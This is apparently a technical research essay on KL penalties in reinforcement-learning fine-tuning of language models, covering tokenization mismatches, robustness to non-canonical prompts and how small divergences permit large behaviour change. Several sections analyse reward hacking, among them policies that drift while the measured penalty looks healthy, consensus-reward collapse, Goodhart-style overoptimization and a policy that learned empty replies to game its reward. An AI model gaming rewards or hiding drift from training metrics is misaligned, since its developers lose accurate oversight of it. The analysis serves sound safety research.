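The only difference is in the last row, where the non-canonical spelling gets a penalty of 8.5 nats if the program scores the sampled tokens and no penalty if it re-encodes the text.

**When both use the sampled tokens**, the penalty estimates the token-sequence KL. The upper bound on the string KL therefore holds, provided the program sums over the whole response and scores each turn after the prompt that the policy actually received. In the example, the non-canonical spelling of B now has the lowest net reward, so training makes it less likely.

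A trainer that receives only text computes both the penalty and the policy update on re-encoded tokens. The penalty is then the canonical-only score, which guarantees nothing about the string KL. But whenever the policy writes B, in any spelling, the credit goes to B's canonical spelling, so training does not directly reinforce the non-canonical one. As the canonical spelling becomes more likely, the penalty starts to reflect the change. In a simple example where the policy is a table of three probabilities that starts at the reference model, the policy ends up writing B about 60% of the time, as intended.

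The protection is weaker for texts that earn low rewards. If B's reward had been below average, the update would have lowered the score of its canonical spelling and left the score of the non-canonical one unchanged. B would become rarer, but a growing share of its remaining occurrences would be non-canonical. In a real network, lowering the probability of one spelling would likely lower that of the others too, but not necessarily by the same factor.

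A trainer could compute the gradient on the policy's sampled tokens but the penalty on re-encoded text if the penalty comes from a program that accepts only text, such as a separate service that holds the reference model. The non-canonical spelling of B then earns the full reward of 1, and the gradient reinforces that spelling. If the canonical spelling stays at its original probability, the policy writes B more and more often, until B appears in 99.3% of its responses. The string KL is then 4.5 nats, compared with 2.1 for the intended policy, while the measured penalty is −0.03 nats.

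The k3 estimator, which is never negative, would not reveal the problem either. For the policy that writes B half the time, k3 applied to canonical spellings of whole responses gives 0.15 nats, while the string KL is 1.61 nats.

An objective of this kind has no best policy. As a policy moves a text's probability from its canonical tokenization to other tokenizations, the reader sees the same text, but the logarithm in the canonical-only score falls without limit as the canonical probability approaches zero. A search over whole policies could therefore raise the penalized reward without limit while leaving the text unchanged. A developer who compares several checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest penalized reward is doing an informal search of this kind.

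Suppose the program computes the penalty on the sampled tokens but the gradient on the re-encoded text. The measured penalty is then correct, at 3.82 nats for the drifted policy, and the upper bound applies to it. But if the program subtracts the penalty from the reward, the update does not act on the spelling that caused the penalty. The non-canonical spelling of B has a net reward of −0.70, and the trainer uses this number to lower the probability of the canonical spelling, which had not diverged. The developer can still see from the measured penalty that something is wrong.

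Programs that penalise each token separately also need a log-ratio for every token that contributes to the gradient. This is true whether they penalise a token for its own log-ratio alone or for all later ones too (the two options that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares). If the policy wrote 28 tokens and re-encoding gives 26, the two lists don't line up, and a program that pairs them by position assigns most of the penalties after the first mismatch to the wrong tokens.

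Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this, because the program then differentiates the log-probabilities of the same tokens it scored. The penalty acts on the sampled tokenization and the reward on the canonical one. Despite this mismatch, both push the policy in the right directions as long as the estimator has a suitable gradient.

### What could start the drift

The runaway example began with a policy that already preferred the non-canonical spelling. The same gradient and penalty behave well when training starts from the reference model, because that policy spells B canonically 99 times out of 100. The canonical spelling therefore receives nearly all of the credit, and the penalty registers nearly all of the change. Within any one batch, both spellings of a text also get the same net reward, so a drift towards the non-canonical spelling would need some other cause.

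One possibility is the k1 estimator placed in the loss. On sampled tokens its gradient averages to zero, as Tang and Munos showed. On re-encoded text it does not. Consider a model that always writes the same text and spells it canonically with probability $\kappa$. With the log-odds of the canonical spelling as the parameter, the average gradient of the log-ratio is

$$\kappa(1-\kappa) + (1-\kappa)(-\kappa) = 0$$

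on sampled tokens, because samples of the two spellings cancel. On re-encoded text every sample counts as canonical, so the average is $1-\kappa$. The optimizer moves against the gradient and makes the canonical spelling less likely. At $\kappa = 0.99$ the push is only $0.01\beta$, but it grows as the canonical share falls, so the process speeds up once it is under way.

k3 in the loss resists this particular failure. If the canonical spelling of a text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, k3 pulls it back up, and the pull is strong when the gap is large. It does nothing about a non-canonical spelling that grows alongside a canonical one whose probability has not changed, which is the situation in the A and B example.

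The reward could also favour a non-canonical spelling, if that spelling helps the policy find the right text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* built a tiny model to show how. The tokenizer has a single token for each three-digit number, and the model is too small to add two such numbers in one step. It can add them if it writes the answer one digit at a time, because each digit gives it another step of computation. Re-encoding turns the three digits into one token, so the model appears to have done the addition in a single step.

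Such a model closely resembles the drifted policy. It gives the correct answer a high probability when written as separate digits and a low probability when written as a single token. Reinforcement learning on sampled tokens would reward the digits, but a penalty on re-encoded text would score only the single token.

The commenter trained the model directly to write digits separately, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but not that it would emerge without such training. They knew of no existing model that had learned it unaided, and current models did not seem to write non-canonical digits. They planned to test whether reinforcement learning would produce the behaviour in GPT-2, whose tokenizer splits numbers erratically, but reported no result. Instructions can affect which tokens a model uses to spell a word. When a small Llama model was told to write "key" and "board" with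 nothing between them, it used the two separate tokens in all eight attempts that produced "keyboard", even though that word has its own token.

Once a policy adopts an unusual spelling, its tendency to repeat tokens within a response would help that spelling persist.

### Has any training run drifted this way?

The nearest documented case is in *AT$^2$PO* (2026), a paper on training agents to answer questions with a search tool. *AT$^2$PO* reports an attempt to reproduce an earlier method, Tree-GRPO, from its published code. With Qwen3 models, training was unstable in several runs and often collapsed completely very early. The code decoded each response to text, appended the search results, and retokenized the whole conversation before updating the policy. After a change to keep the sampled tokens, the policy's entropy and the size of the gradients stayed steady, with no sign of collapse.

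This is good evidence that re-encoding can ruin a run, but the collapse was obvious, whereas a policy that exploited the penalty would look healthy, with high rewards and a low measured KL. The researchers don't report how many tokens re-encoding changed. Dong and Qin found changes in at most 0.08% of tokens, and lossless changes at that rate seem unlikely to cause immediate collapse. The rate may have been higher in these runs because agents write tool calls and other unusual strings, or something other than lossless re-encoding may have contributed.

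In theory, a policy could therefore drift through re-encoded text while the measured penalty stays small, but there is no known example. Few systems are likely to be exposed to this, because many recent recipes, such as T1, have no KL penalty, and a program that keeps the sampled tokens for the gradient will normally use them for the penalty too.

The canonical-only score also can't understate the string KL by much unless the policy's spelling changes a great deal. By the earlier bound, the gap is at most 0.05 nats for a policy that spells every text canonically 95% of the time, which is close to the worst case in the audit. The bound rises to 0.69 nats at 50% and 4.6 nats at 1%. A large gap would require the policy to write most of the affected texts non-canonically.

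Counting the rollouts whose tokens change when re-encoded would make such a policy easy to detect, but existing checks may not report this count. For example, the comparison program in Miles deliberately ignores token differences when the text is the same. LMSYS calls these differences harmless, which is true for a trainer that keeps the sampled tokens. But if the penalty is computed from re-encoded text, a rising count would be the main warning that the measured KL no longer tracks the tokens the policy samples.

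## Does the constraint hold when the prompt is tokenized differently?

A KL penalty does not directly limit how a policy responds to a prompt tokenized non-canonically. Training code tokenizes its prompts canonically, so the penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on canonically tokenized prompts. Any constraint on other tokenizations of the same prompts depends on the network generalizing to them by processing them much like the canonical one. Instruction-tuned models do this fairly well in English and noticeably worse in many other languages.

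### What the penalty covers

The bound on the string KL holds for one prompt at a time, and for a language model a prompt is a token sequence. Let $u$ be any token sequence that decodes to the prompt string $x$, and let

$$D(u) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid u)\big).$$

Training penalizes the average of $D(c(x))$ over the training prompts, where $c(x)$ is the canonical tokenization of the prompt $x$. For any other tokenization $u$, the string KL of the responses is still at most $D(u)$, but training neither measures nor penalizes $D(u)$.

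For the model that answers only "yes" or "no", suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time however the question is tokenized. The policy says "yes" 80% of the time after the canonical tokenization of the question, a divergence of 0.193 nats. If it says "yes" 99% of the time when one word of the question is split into two tokens, the divergence there is 0.637 nats, but the measured penalty is still 0.193 because it is computed only on the canonical tokenization.

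A small divergence on non-canonical prompts can also be a failure, if nothing the policy learned carried over to them. In a model that stored a separate table of probabilities for every prompt token sequence, training would change nothing for non-canonical prompts, so $D(u)$ would be exactly zero and the constraint would hold perfectly.

Real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on canonically tokenized prompts also changes the responses to other tokenizations, and the size of that change has to be measured. If both models responded the same way to every tokenization of a prompt, $D(u)$ would equal $D(c(x))$. The main studies of this question test one model at a time, mostly by checking whether it still answers correctly, so they give only indirect evidence about $D(u)$.

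### How well models read unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the prompts tokenized canonically, character by character, and at random. They drew the random tokenizations with equal probability from all those that split the canonical tokens further. The table shows how much of its canonical performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
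|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some drops were much larger than the average. On an easy set of school science questions, random tokenization lowered Qwen's score from 94.4% to 92.2%, but OLMo-2's fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. Performance also fell as the text was split into smaller tokens. These tests are harsh because they change far more tokens than re-encoding usually does.

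However, accuracy is a loose measure of whether the responses are the same, because a model can get equally many questions right under two tokenizations and still write quite different text. Changing the tokenization can also improve a model's abilities. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do when they write commas, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

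### Robustness appears mostly with supervised fine-tuning

Base models, which have had only pretraining, cannot continue character-level prompts fluently. At most 32% of the words that the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 wrote after such prompts were among the 10,000 most common English words. One response to a question about entertaining contains "haviin gauests at your hoome". Most of the improvement comes with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example instructions and responses.

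The base models can apparently recognize words given in non-canonical tokens. When asked to repeat such a word, the base Llama model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. But neither did much better than chance at telling a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model process the prompt as if it were full of typos, and that a base model continues in the same style, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the instruction is written.

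Their experiments with a small Llama model support this. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its responses to character-level prompts were common English words, compared with 7% when they joined the instruction and response without a chat template. The model seems to need a clear boundary between the user's text and its own.

If reinforcement learning starts from a base model, the reference model's response to a character-level prompt is close to gibberish. A policy that answered fluently would have a large $D(u)$, but that would be better than staying close to the reference model. This is less of a problem if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning.

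In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside three instruction-tuned models. A language model's layers run in sequence, and each produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. When the input was split into single characters, the hidden states still contained the identities of 51% to 97% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Removing this information from the early layers onward sharply lowered accuracy, but removing it only in late layers made little difference.

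The share of canonical tokens a model recovers doesn't by itself predict how much accuracy it loses when the prompt is tokenized differently. On easy science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the canonical tokens and lost 36 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% and lost two points. Part of the reason may be that Llama recovers most of these tokens only in its middle and late layers.

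### Differences that remain

Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. They gave each checkpoint the same programming prompts in canonical and randomly re-split tokens, and compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt. As training went on, the average difference shrank but did not vanish in the early and middle layers, and it grew in the final layer.

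The growth in that last result may be partly due to scale, because only a normalization, which rescales the hidden state, separates this model's final layer from the one before it. Prompts with typing errors also produced the growth, so it is not specific to tokenization.

The trained model can read randomly tokenized text almost perfectly. Jain and colleagues gave it Wikipedia passages split into tokens at random, followed by the same passages in their canonical tokenization, with a note that the two texts were identical. The average loss on the canonical copy was about 0.06 nats per token, compared with roughly 2.5 nats without the first copy.

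Yet changing only how a prompt is tokenized changes which problems the model solves. Jain and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. They gave the model up to 151 tokenizations of each prompt and always took its most likely next token, so any difference in the program came from the prompt's tokens. With non-canonical tokenizations, the model failed more often on average, but it also solved some problems it never solved in repeated random sampling from the canonical prompt. For one problem, 13 of 256 random tokenizations led to a working program. Joining tokens in those 13 prompts step by step produced another 374 working tokenizations, but the search never reached the canonical one.

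So the finished policy's responses depend on how the prompt is tokenized. This dependence doesn't determine how large $D(u)$ is, because the reference model's responses may shift in a similar way.

The closest thing to a test of reinforcement learning compares OLMo-2 at successive stages of training. Failure rates on HumanEval fell together for canonical and re-split prompts, early in pretraining and again, sharply, at supervised fine-tuning. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, changed them little under either tokenization. A KL penalty would apply at this stage, which in this case produced no visible gap between tokenizations, though a pass rate on short programs would miss most changes in what a model writes.

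### Languages other than English

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the benchmark tests in 27 languages. The table shows the drop relative to canonical performance, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
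| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drop under random tokenization is about twice the 12.3% implied by Zheng and colleagues' English results, although the benchmarks differ. Llama's worst result was on school mathematics, where character-level tokenization lowered its score by nearly half.

Robustness tends to be weakest in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. When Ghosh and Jyothi made the tokens finer, performance in English held up comparatively well, while Basque and Hungarian were among the languages where Qwen's performance declined most. Bengali is an exception for Qwen because its canonical tokenization is already close to single characters, which leaves little to split. Random tokenization lowered Qwen's accuracy on Bengali science questions from 57.7% to 52.6%, while the accuracy of Gemma, whose tokenizer uses longer pieces for Bengali, fell from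 65.6% to 53.8%.

Non-canonical prompts are usually longer, which could itself confuse a model, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, and it rose slightly in French. They conclude that the gap largely persists when length is held fixed. But the gap averages only 2.8 percentage points over the 24 languages they list, so length or the number of splits probably accounts for a good part of the larger drops.

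Larger models do somewhat better under random tokenization. Performance on school mathematics dropped by 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and by 16.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

### Can more training close the gap?

Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen on English science questions, using up to 30 tokenizations of each, and describe this as an effective remedy. The best version raised average accuracy across languages from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokenization and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random tokenization. But the relative drop from canonical to random was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after, so the model became more accurate without becoming less sensitive to tokenization.

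Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, had more success with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and puzzles about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical prompts, random tokenizations reduced the model's accuracy by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on prompts with enough randomly split tokens, its accuracy was almost constant however finely they split the test prompts, and it lost no accuracy on canonical ones. The difference in results may be due to the amount of training data, since they used 10,000 examples with ten random tokenizations each and Ghosh and Jyothi had 1,116 questions. Steger and colleagues also tested the model on the same kind of puzzle it had trained on.

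Neither experiment used reinforcement learning. If a developer trained with reinforcement learning on non-canonical prompts too, the penalty would include $D(u)$ directly, and the constraint would no longer depend on generalization alone.

Ordinary post-training narrows the difference between tokenizations, as the results on supervised fine-tuning show, but not equally for everything a model learns. Dong and Qin note that refusals learned on canonical prompts do not always carry over to other tokenizations.

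### Who chooses the tokens?

Most users cannot choose how their prompts are tokenized. A service that accepts only text converts it to the canonical token sequence itself, so the gap probably rarely matters for what people type into a chat window. But some hosting services also accept prompts as lists of tokens, as the documentation for Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* states, and anyone who runs an open model controls its input completely.

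A text-only service also makes the tokenization of a conversation's history canonical, because it re-encodes the whole conversation at every turn. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), ordinary text usually keeps the same tokens when it is decoded and re-encoded.

The model's own output can also contain non-canonical tokens. Each new token in a response depends on all the earlier ones, so a model that has tokenized a word non-canonically conditions on those tokens for the rest of the response and tends to reuse them. This is consistent with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that models answer non-canonical prompts in canonical tokens, because the non-canonical tokens they studied were in the user's turn. The problem is probably most common outside English, where models write more non-canonical text.

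The penalty covers different tokenizations that the policy itself produces if the trainer keeps the sampled token IDs, because it then averages over the prefixes the policy samples. But a rare tokenization has very little weight in that average, so the policy could behave quite differently from the reference model after one and barely increase the penalty.

Training systems that keep the sampled tokens, such as ProRL Agent from Zhang and colleagues, also carry them from one turn to the next. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a framework in which the server overrides any tokens the agent program supplies, so a non-canonical history can come from the model's sampling but not from the program's choice of tokens.

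These systems add text in separately tokenized pieces, which can itself create a non-canonical sequence even if every piece is canonical. Dong and Qin checked 8,564 places in worked mathematics solutions where a calculator's output meets the model's text. At 19 of them, tokenizing the two sides together gave different tokens from tokenizing them separately. In all 19 cases, the tokenizer joined an equals sign to the decimal point or minus sign that followed.

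A model trained with these methods may later run behind a service that re-encodes its history. It then reads earlier turns in their canonical tokenization, whereas in training it read them as the tokens that were sampled. Where the two differ, the penalty covered the tokenization that is unusual in deployment. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem with chat templates, in which a missing line break or an extra space in the production template can seriously degrade a model trained on stored tokens. The Laguna developers therefore check after every generation step that the template reproduces the text of the conversation exactly. This check compares strings, so it would not catch a history with the same text but different tokens.

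For ordinary words, such differences are few and probably harmless. They matter more for the markers that structure a conversation, each of which is a single reserved token. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that a model sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unmodified, sometimes wrote such a marker in the wrong place. The server then re-encoded the leaked marker as several ordinary tokens. The next prompt contained the same characters, but they no longer functioned as a marker, and the corrupted turn stayed in the history.

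## How much can behaviour change when the divergence over strings is small?

Behaviour can change a great deal. A string KL of about 4 nats is enough to turn an error that the reference model makes once in 10,000 responses into one that the policy makes in half of its responses. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.004 nats per token, which would look negligible in a training log. The string KL limits such changes, but the limit depends on how rare the behaviour was in the reference model, not on how harmful it is.

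### What it costs to make a rare event common

An event here is any property of a response that someone could check by reading it, such as "contains a given error". Let $q$ be its probability under the reference model and $p$ its probability under the policy. Then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left side is the KL divergence for a yes/no question, so this is a case of the data processing inequality. The table gives the left side in nats.

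| Probability under the reference model | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 9.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |

This is the smallest divergence that allows the change, and one policy achieves it. It multiplies the probability of every response containing the error by one factor and the probability of every other response by another, so it differs from the reference model only in how often the error occurs. Making a 1-in-10,000 error certain requires a divergence of 9.21 nats, which is under 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

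If the string KL is known, the same inequality gives the highest probability the error can reach. At 0.1 nats, a 1-in-10,000 error can rise to at most 2.3%. At 0.01 nats it can rise to 0.38%, which is still 38 times its original rate. If the reference model writes a wrong drug dose and an unusual greeting equally often, raising either to a given probability requires the same minimum KL.

Whether training produces such a change depends on the reward. Suppose the error starts in 1 of 10,000 responses, and a faulty checker gives a reward of 1 to responses with the error and 0 to all others. At $\beta = 0.001$, the coefficient Tang and Munos used for competition mathematics, the penalty for making the error certain is only 0.009. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the best policy as a prior belief updated by the reward. Here the update multiplies the odds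 of the error by $e^{1/\beta}$. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, which raises the share of responses with the error to 69%.

### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of every event at once, however common the event was:

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})}.$$

It is nearly exact for an event that starts at 50%. At 0.1 nats, such an event can rise to 72.0%, and Pinsker's inequality gives 72.4%. For rare events it is much looser than the event bound:

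| String KL (nats) | Largest change in any probability, by Pinsker | Highest probability of a 1-in-10,000 event, by the event bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 points | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 8.6% |
| 2 | 100 points | 28% |

Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the divergence over strings reaches 2 nats, because its bound on the change in any probability is then at least 100 percentage points, and no probability can change by more than that. A 1,000-token response reaches 2 nats at an average of 0.002 nats per token.

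*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) applies the inequality to single tokens to check how far compression has changed a model. One compressed model has a mean divergence from the original of 0.0019 nats per token on Wikipedia text. This limits the average change in next-token probabilities to about 3 percentage points, and the two models agree on the most likely next token at 97.3% of positions. Koike-Akino notes that whole responses can still differ. If the disagreements were evenly spread and both models always chose the most likely token, their responses would first differ after about 37 tokens.

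### Training changes a small share of tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, finds that reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes a few positions a lot rather than every position a little, so an average per token is not a fair summary of the change. The study compares a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two trained versions, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other using SimpleRL, which restricts updates more tightly. The trained models wrote solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and the researchers compared each trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position.

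The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats, was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose again slightly at the end. Many tokens in a worked solution, such as digits and operators, are almost forced, which must explain part of why so few positions changed. But supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so the mathematical text isn't the only reason.

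To test whether these few positions matter, the researchers let one model write and replaced its token with the other model's wherever the two diverged strongly. Once they reached a set limit on replacements, the first model finished alone. The table shows roughly how many tokens had to be changed to reach the other model's accuracy.

| Recipe | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
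|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually with more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Most of the swapped-in tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, but they led to different reasoning later on.

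Training also rarely promoted tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. Where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Making a token more likely adds little KL divergence when the reference model already gives it a reasonable probability.

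Even so, the total KL may not be small. Raising a token's probability from 30% to 90% adds 0.79 nats, so 38 such changes would add about 30 nats, or 0.03 nats per token in a response of that length. The study doesn't report the total KL. Its results show that changing a few per cent of tokens can triple accuracy, and that an average over all positions would hide where the changes are.

### Changing the answer instead of the reasoning

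*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the change was concentrated in the final answer. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and the program rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common answer among the eight. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, until the policy gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems.

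The objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. During the collapse, the divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. Training stayed stable when Ye and colleagues removed both the reward and the penalty from the answer tokens. Giving those tokens a quarter of the usual reward gradient also kept it stable, but half led to gradual decline and three quarters to rapid collapse.

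Their explanation is that the penalty grows at every position where the policy departs from the reference model. The reward depends only on the answer, so a policy that collapses just the answer is penalised at a few positions, whereas one that also collapses its reasoning is penalised at many. That comparison is correct, but it omits a policy with a smaller penalty. Suppose the reference model reasons its way to 5 half the time and to 7 half the time, then writes the answer it has reached with probability 0.99. A policy can always answer 5 by changing only the last step, but the average penalty is 2.31 nats, almost all of it from overriding reasoning that led to 7. If the policy instead favours whole responses that end in 5, the penalty is only 0.69 nats.

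Changing the answer alone never incurs a smaller KL penalty than reweighting whole responses in this way. The answer tokens probably change first because they are easier to learn. Changing the same few parameters raises the probability of an answer after any problem, while better-targeted reasoning has to be learned case by case. So the penalty did not cause the shortcut, but at this strength it did not prevent it.

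Ye and colleagues report that the collapsed policy had near-zero accuracy and low KL. They plot the KL loss multiplied by its coefficient, which makes any value look small, although another method's curve spiked on the same scale. The main experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Training with a correct answer key did not lead to collapse. A policy that always gives the same answer earns the full reward when the reward is based on agreement, but very little when it is based on an answer key.

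### Optimizing a flawed reward

The event bound gives the KL divergence that a bad behaviour requires, and optimizing a flawed reward can lead to that behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs. The reference model writes two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is positively correlated with quality under the reference model, so it would pass an ordinary check. But the rare third output triggers a spurious part of the reward and scores highest, so optimization makes it more likely. A model that always writes the third output has a KL divergence of only 3.91 nats from the reference model.

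Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on GPT-3 models, which are now mainly of historical interest. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the true score in reinforcement learning followed

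$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score falls back to its starting level when the KL is about 7.4 times ($e^2$) its value at the peak, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

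Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward model's score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the true score. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL at which the true score peaks does not carry over between methods. The simplest alternative to reinforcement learning is to sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward, which changes the policy by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Even choosing the best of 60,000 responses changes it by only 10 nats. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL for comparable gains. Gao and colleagues conclude that some changes increase KL without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL.

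### Rewards with extreme errors

For some rewards, no KL limit above zero is tight enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reward that is the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that extreme values are rarer and rarer but never as rare as an exponential curve would make them, a policy can reach any average reward at any KL above zero. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

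The policy in the proof almost always behaves like the reference model and occasionally writes a response with an enormous reward. Suppose it makes rewards above some threshold $t$ occur with probability $10/t$, which adds about 10 or more to the average. The cost depends on how rare such rewards were before:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability | Cost if the old probability was $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | Cost if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
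|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with less KL divergence by producing responses with rarer and more extreme rewards. If those extreme rewards come from error in the reward, the responses are no more useful on average than the reference model's. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tails are light and the error is independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy as useful as one likes.

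Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, using random tokens, text from a chat model, and a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search was not exhaustive, and they say light tails alone don't explain why true scores fell in the earlier experiments. They suggest that responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

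Rewards of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, so this theorem does not apply to training on checkable answers with such rewards. The event bound still applies, because raising the probability of a response that fools the checker can add little KL divergence, even if that response earns a reward of only 1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second, so the penalty is larger for pursuing more extreme rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed reward distributions.

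They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because their reward model also appeared to be light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With the KL penalty, training was unstable, and a higher training reward did not reliably come with a higher score from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties made training more stable and the relationship between the two scores more consistent. The experiment supports the theory about what heavy tails would do, but it is not evidence that ordinary reward models have them.

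### When the reference model is itself uncertain

A limit on divergence from the reference model is only as good as the reference model, which usually began as an imitation of human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator has to give some probability to things the people it imitates would never do, because it can't rule them out in a new situation. Simple behaviours get the largest share of this probability, and reinforcement learning can then amplify them.

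"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that a small KL divergence can allow a large change in behaviour when the base model is an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After an event that has never occurred before, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event, and not on how long the policy then continues. More training data reduces the problem only very slowly, by making simple unprecedented events rarer. No real model works like this imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment.

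In the experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so the policy learned to leave the teacher's lines empty, which led to empty replies from the student. Most of the permitted divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral also assigned high probability to more empty lines, so each further one added very little divergence.

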